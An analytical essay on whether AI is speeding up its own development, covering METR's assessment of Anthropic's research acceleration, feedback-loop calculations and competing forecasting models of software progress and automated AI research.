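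By October 2026, Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence.

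Even taken literally, this doubling may amount to less than 15% per ECI point. To reach 15%, it would have to come from a gain of fewer than 4.5 points, which is about eight weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

### Evidence from research budgets

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the response of research effort without asking anyone how productive they feel:

response of research effort = γ × S

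S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. Gamma (γ) measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of a weaker one. An older study of the trade-off between training and inference compute suggests a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, meaning one more ECI point is worth the same as 15 to 30% more AI labor.

If γ is 0.3, the response reaches 15% only when a company spends about half its research budget on running AI. If γ is 0.15, no share of the budget is large enough to reach 15%. AI companies have not published this share (S). These estimates of γ combine two studies that used different tasks and old models, so they may not apply to current agents.

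The closest public figure is from OpenAI, which reported in its launch post for GPT-5.6 that the share of research compute used to run AI coding systems rose 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%. This growth has two opposite effects on the calibration. It raises S, and therefore the response of research effort, but it also means that research input has been growing faster than threefold, which lowers the estimate of r.

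Suppose running AI averaged 5% of research spending over those months while everything else grew threefold a year. Research input would then have grown about 4.5-fold a year. With the fourfold productivity gain, A would have to grow about 14-fold a year, rather than 7-fold, to reach the threshold. Recent high estimates for A therefore need to be compared with equally recent figures for research input. Cunningham and colleagues avoid a mismatch in dates by using older growth rates for both.

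### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR conducted about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

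The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the history of algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic denied a few requests.

METR's main measurement, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

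The interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of analysis. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the acceleration to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's overall estimate of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks.

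METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, mainly by assisting researchers, but considers this figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it. Releasing it would therefore narrow the dispute but not end it.

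The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher value as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

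### Other explanations for the speedup

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but experiments also use compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Accounting for these extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's model, for example, if labor and compute increase by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined gain in log points, and 55% of 80% is 44%. Better AI may have led the company to buy the extra chips, but the resulting progress would not continue with a fixed stock of chips.

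The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may reflect its late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still weak then. If Anthropic's speedup had the same cause, the two would be one-time gains at separate companies rather than two successive speedups across the industry.

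This explanation fits the figure of 1.4 for all developers and METR's caution about late 2025. It explains less well why METR, after seeing internal evidence, attributes most of the speedup in October 2026 to AI.

METR's curve can be interpreted in more than one way. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. The jump would then come from training a larger kind of model.

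OpenAI gives AI less credit for AI progress than METR does. Pachocki credits the 2026 gains mainly to long-term research and compute, but says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI was explaining a fall in pretraining loss, while METR was explaining benchmark scores that also reflect later training. METR also counts ordinary assistance to researchers, which OpenAI may not include in what it calls automation.

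### Why a doubled pace is not proof

Even if AI caused the whole speedup, the acceleration might not sustain itself. Suppose AI doubles research input once and then stops improving. If r and λ (the exponent for duplicated effort) are both 1, and other research inputs keep growing threefold a year, A grows fivefold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. Its growth rate doubles at first, then falls almost back to its original level by the third year.

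AI that keeps improving can raise the pace permanently, but the loop can still be too weak to run without new people and chips. If the loop strength is 0.5, a 1% improvement eventually brings another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, if staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, the growth of effective compute settles at

1 / (1 − loop strength)

times its rate without feedback. A loop strength of 0.5 is therefore enough to double the pace. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration METR measured, the implied strength is 0.42. A threefold pace caused entirely by AI would imply 0.67, which is still below 1.

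The formula applies only once the pace has settled. If the loop strength were above 1, the pace would keep rising and would pass twice the old rate, so we can't tell from a measured doubling alone whether the pace has settled or is still rising.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and is not confident in this conclusion. A year without bottlenecks would also reveal little about progress with a fixed supply of chips, because companies are still adding more.

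### What a test would need

A direct test would measure how much research effort rises with each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues recommend a randomized trial to measure how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one. This would avoid the problem that ended METR's earlier trials, since nobody would have to work without AI.

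The trial should compare models that are several points apart. With a one-point gap, a company would have to tell a 15% productivity gain from a 9% one, which would be difficult because research is so unpredictable. With a five-point gap, the same returns would make the teams with the newer model 2.2 times as productive in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. The trial would also have to measure research results, such as the training compute saved by the teams' discoveries, because faster coding may not bring faster discoveries.

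To calculate a loop strength from the result, the company would need its own growth rates for A and for research input, counting staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI separately. Anthropic gave METR data on most of these, so a leading company could probably do the calculation already. The company would have to repeat the calculation for each generation of models, because the return per point is changing.

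Outsiders can watch the shape of the capability trend. Epoch AI has compared several shapes, including a straight line with one break and curves that keep getting steeper. With a loop strength below 1, the trend should eventually settle into a steeper straight line, while with a strength above 1, the slope should keep rising even after allowing for growth in staff and chips. Anthropic's break is only about a year old, and a few more generations of models would make these two cases easier to tell apart.

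## How forecasts change with the model

Until the shape of the trend is clearer, forecasters have to choose a model of software progress. Models that give similar accounts of past progress can produce vastly different forecasts for a future in which the numbers of chips and staff stop growing.

### Five years with fixed compute and staff

A simple calculation, not a published forecast, illustrates how far the models' forecasts can diverge. Software efficiency, A, starts at 1, and its initial growth rate, g, is 3 times a year, which is ln 3, or 1.10 log points. Compute and the number of human researchers then stay fixed for five years. The exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1.

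If software follows a fixed trend, A reaches 3⁵, or 243.

If people do all the research, Jones's equation reduces to dA/dt = g A^(1−β) = g. A rises by 1.10 every year and reaches 1 + 5 × 1.10 = 6.5 after five years.

If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, the right side gains a factor of A^λ. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, so with β at 1, λ equals r:

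dA/dt = g A^r

Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating from A = 1 gives, for any r except 1,

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r) g t]^(1/(1−r))

If r is 0.7, A after five years is (1 + 0.3 × 1.10 × 5)^(1/0.3), or about 26. If r is 1, the equation is dA/dt = gA, which is the fixed trend again. If r is 1.3, the term in parentheses becomes 1 − 0.33t, which reaches zero after 3.03 years, and from then on A has no finite value.

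| Assumption | A after 1 year, β = 1 | A after 5 years, β = 1 | A after 5 years, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | 3.0 | 243 | 243 |
| Research without AI feedback | 2.1 | 6.5 | 32 |
| Full feedback, r = 0.7 | 2.6 | 26 | 99 |
| Full feedback, r = 1 | 3.0 | 243 | 243 |
| Full feedback, r = 1.3 | 3.8 | No finite value after about 3 years | 1,190 |

When r is 0.7, full automation produces four times as much progress as the human team would have made, but only about a tenth as much as if the old trend had continued. A forecaster who extends the trend through a freeze in chips and hiring is therefore assuming either that research effort doesn't matter or that AI has taken over the research and r is 1.

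The gaps are much smaller when β is 0.25, the value implied by Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions. With a lower β, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly, so progress slows less when staff and chips stop growing. For the same r, a lower β also means a lower λ, so extra AI researchers speed up progress less.

The three-year figure for an r of 1.3 is also somewhat short. It is calculated with β at 1, so λ has to be 1.3. Doubling the researchers would then more than double the speed of research, even though some of them would repeat each other's work. If λ is 1 and β is 0.77, r is still 1.3, but A takes about four years to become infinite.

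In reality, A cannot become infinite. In the three-year case, A takes 2.7 years to rise a thousandfold, another four months to rise a thousandfold again, and less than three weeks to go from there to infinity. Training a single model can take longer than those last three weeks. Better software can also do only so much with fixed chips. *GATE* notes that many standard algorithms already match a theoretical lower bound on their running time, and Davidson and Houlden point out that no program could make a basic calculator perform like a top human expert.

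### Software that responds to spending

*GATE* builds such a limit into its equation for software. It also measures research input in dollars, so it doesn't have to count human or AI researchers:

growth of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β) × (ln A_max − ln A) / (ln A_max − ln A₀)

I is total spending on software research, θ sets the units, A₀ is the starting efficiency and A_max is the highest efficiency software could reach. The fraction starts at 1 and falls to 0 when efficiency reaches A_max. Halfway from A₀ to A_max on a logarithmic scale, growth is half what it would be without the limit.

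Adding this fraction to the five-year comparison, with a limit of one million, reduces the fixed trend's result from 243 to 93. With an r of 1.3, A reaches about 940,000 instead of becoming infinite. The limit slows progress long before software gets near it, so a forecaster using this equation must estimate the limit to predict even fairly modest gains.

AI helps software research in *GATE* mainly by making the world richer. As AI automates tasks, output rises, and an imaginary planner divides it between consumption, chips, other capital and research to maximize the value of consumption over time. This differs from the feedback loop in which better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers. If AI let a company buy a hundred times as much research labour for the same money, research spending (*I*) would not change, so a user would have to represent the gain by raising θ or λ.

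*GATE* is a tool for exploring scenarios and doesn't give a single forecast. Its outcome depends most on what Epoch AI calls the FLOP gap. In the model, the share of economic tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level until effective training compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until AI can do every task. The FLOP gap is the number of orders of magnitude between those two points. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, a gap of 4 would mean four years between the first large effects on the economy and full automation, and a gap of 8 would mean eight. Using more compute to run a trained model can also extend its abilities, up to a limit. In one of Epoch AI's examples, 100 times the inference compute has the same effect as 10 times the training compute.

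Software progress in *GATE* also depends on how the planner decides to invest. In an optional version, the planner thinks automation may stall before AI can do every task, and learns only gradually that it won't. The planner therefore invests less or later, which slows research. In another option, the planner ignores the benefits of research that spill over to others, so society spends too little on research. Neither option would affect software progress in a model where it follows a fixed trend.

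Epoch AI thinks *GATE* may underestimate growth because it leaves out AI's contribution to technology outside computing. The model also leaves out data shortages, so its timelines could be too short.

### How fast an automated laboratory could go

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when a company automates all its AI research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed. They assume nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand the results.

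Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much this would speed up software progress at the start. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15-fold. Speed helps more than numbers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. Davidson and Houlden also used a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct estimates averaged a fivefold speed-up for AI progress as a whole, which implies tenfold for software alone. The same researchers' estimates for separate sources of progress implied 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easy improvements.

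They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting greater capability as if it were extra copies of an AI researcher. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days. At their median r of 1.2, the next takes about 3% less time. But r falls steadily as software approaches its limit. On median assumptions, it drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

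Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limit of software efficiency by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning. If the first AI to automate research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, it is four orders of magnitude less efficient. They allow for a gap of two to six, and add another four to ten for improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent growth rate of effective compute. They admit that much of this is guesswork. The largest historical gain they could find was two orders of magnitude in three years.

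The simulation draws random values for the inputs and counts how often a given amount of progress fits into a short period. It assumes that software supplied about half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The right-hand column below comes from a separate calculation of how often the initial speed-up would be enough if the pace then stayed constant.

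| Progress at the recent rate | Davidson and Houlden's result | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The two columns nearly match for progress over a year, because some runs accelerate, others slow down, and the effects roughly cancel. The initial speed-up therefore affects the headline result more than any other assumption, even though r gets more attention. Feedback matters more for short bursts. Without it, ten years of progress could never fit into four months, because that would take a 60-fold speed-up and the range for the initial speed-up stops at 32.

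This relies heavily on five people's opinions and a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is exactly 1. If σ is well below 1, a 900-fold increase in labour might bring only a small speed-up. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers, and conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now, but not 30 times, unless AI finds an entirely new approach. Allowing time to train new models changes their results by at most two percentage points.

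Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates after the jump. In Tadepalli's model, progress could keep accelerating indefinitely in 49% of draws, and growth in efficiency causes most of the uncertainty. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Davidson and Houlden assume that progress can't accelerate indefinitely.

### If only experimental compute matters

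In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, 900 times the researchers would make no difference at all. They assume that compute for experiments is the only input to better software. On a steady path, this gives

growth of A = r × growth of experimental compute

AI's time horizon depends on effective training compute:

growth of horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + growth of A)

If companies keep dividing their compute between experiments and training in the same proportion, both kinds grow at the same rate and the equations combine:

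growth of horizon = 0.45 × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. If software had followed its own trend at the estimated 1.265 log points a year, the same slowdown would have cut the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. Most of the additional predicted delay comes from the assumption that software progress depends on compute.

Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In the projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly. Their model forecasts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen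 after compute growth slows.

The first of two checks on the model's simplifications adds human researchers. If their number keeps growing by 1.6 times a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation appears to give labour a weight of two thirds, which is the weight Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute. Swapping the weights would bring the figure closer to 50%. The check leaves out AI systems that do research, the possibility that matters most for an acceleration.

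The other check uses a curve instead of a straight line, so that compute can become less effective at lengthening the horizon as models grow. The curve fits the two model families slightly better, and it increases the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. If the gains from compute do shrink this way, the main forecast understates the delays.

The equation also ignores the time software takes to adjust. If compute stopped growing, the equation would predict no further software progress, but researchers with a fixed number of chips would still make discoveries. In the five-year comparison, such a team improves software 6.5-fold. Whitfill and colleagues justify this simplification by noting that adjustment takes only months while compute is growing fast, but adjustment would take much longer in a deep slowdown.

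The paper calls its central assumption contestable and says its forecast holds only until AI-driven acceleration begins, if it does. The forecast also starts from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. More recent models have improved faster than that, so the forecast dates are probably less useful than the estimated delays.

### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

A forecast with fixed compute ignores how AI could change the supply of chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this effect in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by modelling several fields of research in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers, who can also design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. In a second feedback loop, research raises economic output, which pays for more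 research.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that people in an ordinary economy save part of what they produce and invest it in more capital. Each addition raises output by less than the one before, so growth settles at a steady rate. Investment can't directly produce more workers, but it can produce more AI labour, which makes new feedback loops possible.

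Growth becomes explosive in the model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point where the equations stop giving finite values, as happened to A with an r of 1.3.

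It may seem odd that 5% could matter, but a rough calculation, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how it can. Suppose the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to both software efficiency and chip efficiency. If AI does all software research and a share f of chip research, progress accelerates when

r for software + f × r for chips > 1

If r for chips is 6, which is within Eth and Davidson's range but may be too high, automating 5% of chip research adds 0.3. That would bring software with an r of 0.7, where progress would otherwise slow down, to the threshold.

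In reality this loop would be slower than the one within software, because companies have to manufacture and buy better chips before they can use them. The formula also assumes that tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another. If the 95% of chip research that people still do limits overall progress, automating the other 5% could achieve very little.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The result depends most on that pace. The six-year figure therefore assumes a given amount of automation, and predicting when AI will be able to do the work requires another model.

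### Forecasts based on how much AI speeds up coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict that date. Its model centres on the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model then covers how AI takes over the rest of AI research.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder in the other direction, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

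In the August 2026 version of its forecast, the AI Futures Project estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive by separately extrapolating METR's time horizon, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The group trusts uplift most because the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon or revenue that would correspond to one.

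A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one estimate at a time affects this waiting time.

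| Estimates | Doublings needed | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 5.0 | 25 |
| Uplift of 1.2 now | 6.6 | 33 |

The estimate of present uplift moves the date most in this table, and the evidence for it is poor. METR's trials gave 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and staff at Anthropic reported 4. The doubling time comes largely from the same staff surveys. Constant exaggeration in the answers would barely affect it, but exaggeration that grew with each new model would make uplift seem to double faster than it does.

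In the simple version, faster coding also falls short of making progress self-sustaining. The group assumes that capability currently rises by 15 ECI points a year. With a five-month doubling time, each point therefore adds about 5.5% to coding speed when uplift is 2, and 10.5% when it is 20. Both figures are below the 15% gain in research effort per point that self-sustaining progress requires in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, and coding is only part of research.

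After the Automated Coder, the forecast depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. The AI Futures Project says the biggest reason its members disagree about this stage is that they expect AI's taste to improve at different rates. Kokotajlo's median estimate for this rate is 3 on the model's scale. Eli Lifland, another member, raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing an early evaluation of AI research taste.

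The August version also corrects two simplifications. The model now simulates the training run that turns better software into a more capable AI, which makes the later stage slower. It also no longer assumes that people would achieve today's pace without AI, which meant counting AI's help twice, once in the current trend and again as a boost to it.

All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for more confidence. But the methods use the same forecast of effective compute, so if chips run short or software improves more slowly than forecast, all three dates will move together. The authors also chose many of the inputs by judgment, and concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that supported their existing views. They assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

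METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether forecasts need this much detail. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and leaves out both full automation of coding and superhuman research taste. If compute and algorithms continue on their current trends, AI still does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 in the median run. The date of automation thus depends less on the detailed mechanism than one might expect, but the amount of software progress that follows remains uncertain, with AI efficiency rising between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035 in most runs.

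### How past forecasts fared

On the whole, forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

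In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but his estimates of where AI capabilities would be by the end of 2026 if the trend continued were also too low, even though readers had accused him of believing company hype.

The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how AI might develop month by month. It finds that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. The scenario was right about the automation of coding in early 2026, but China has not merged its leading AI projects as the scenario described.

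These scores help in deciding whose dates to take seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about which model of software progress is right, partly because the models have not yet had time to diverge. Even with chips and staff frozen, the five versions in the opening comparison range only from 2.1-fold to 3.8-fold after a year when β is 1. Published estimates of past growth in A vary by more than that. Neither chips nor staff were frozen in the 18 months that Todd scored, so a fixed trend and a feedback loop could have produced nearly the same results.

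A good model can also give a bad date if one of its inputs is wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report forecast human-level AI by estimating how much effective compute it would need and when companies could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report was right about the importance of compute and most of its other premises, but its central date in the 2050s now looks about 20 years too late. Davidson's 2023 version added AI that improves AI, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Even 2043 looks late. AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, so leaving out that feedback can't explain most of the original error.

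Two forecasts can use the same equations and still differ by more than a decade because they assume different growth rates. If AI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute to reach some milestone, it will get there in 10 years at tenfold annual growth, but in 21 years at threefold growth.

Since publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, but the scenario stayed roughly on schedule. A forecaster who overestimates AI's contribution and underestimates the growth of compute may still get the date right because the errors cancel, and then be badly wrong when either AI's contribution or compute growth changes.

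A hundred forecasts of the same 18 months are not independent tests. If reinforcement learning worked better than almost anyone expected, that alone would have made most of the forecasts too low. Company leaders may have scored well because they had seen unreleased models and knew how much they planned to spend, not because they had a better theory of progress.

Scoring forecasts would test the models better if forecasters published their expected paths for compute, staff and software efficiency along with their dates. Graders could then put the actual figures for compute and staff into each model and check whether it gave the right software efficiency. This check would be most informative if the inputs grew at different rates. If compute growth slowed while AI labour kept growing, for example, Whitfill and colleagues' equation would predict slower software progress, while a model with strong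 feedback from AI researchers would predict that progress could continue or even speed up.
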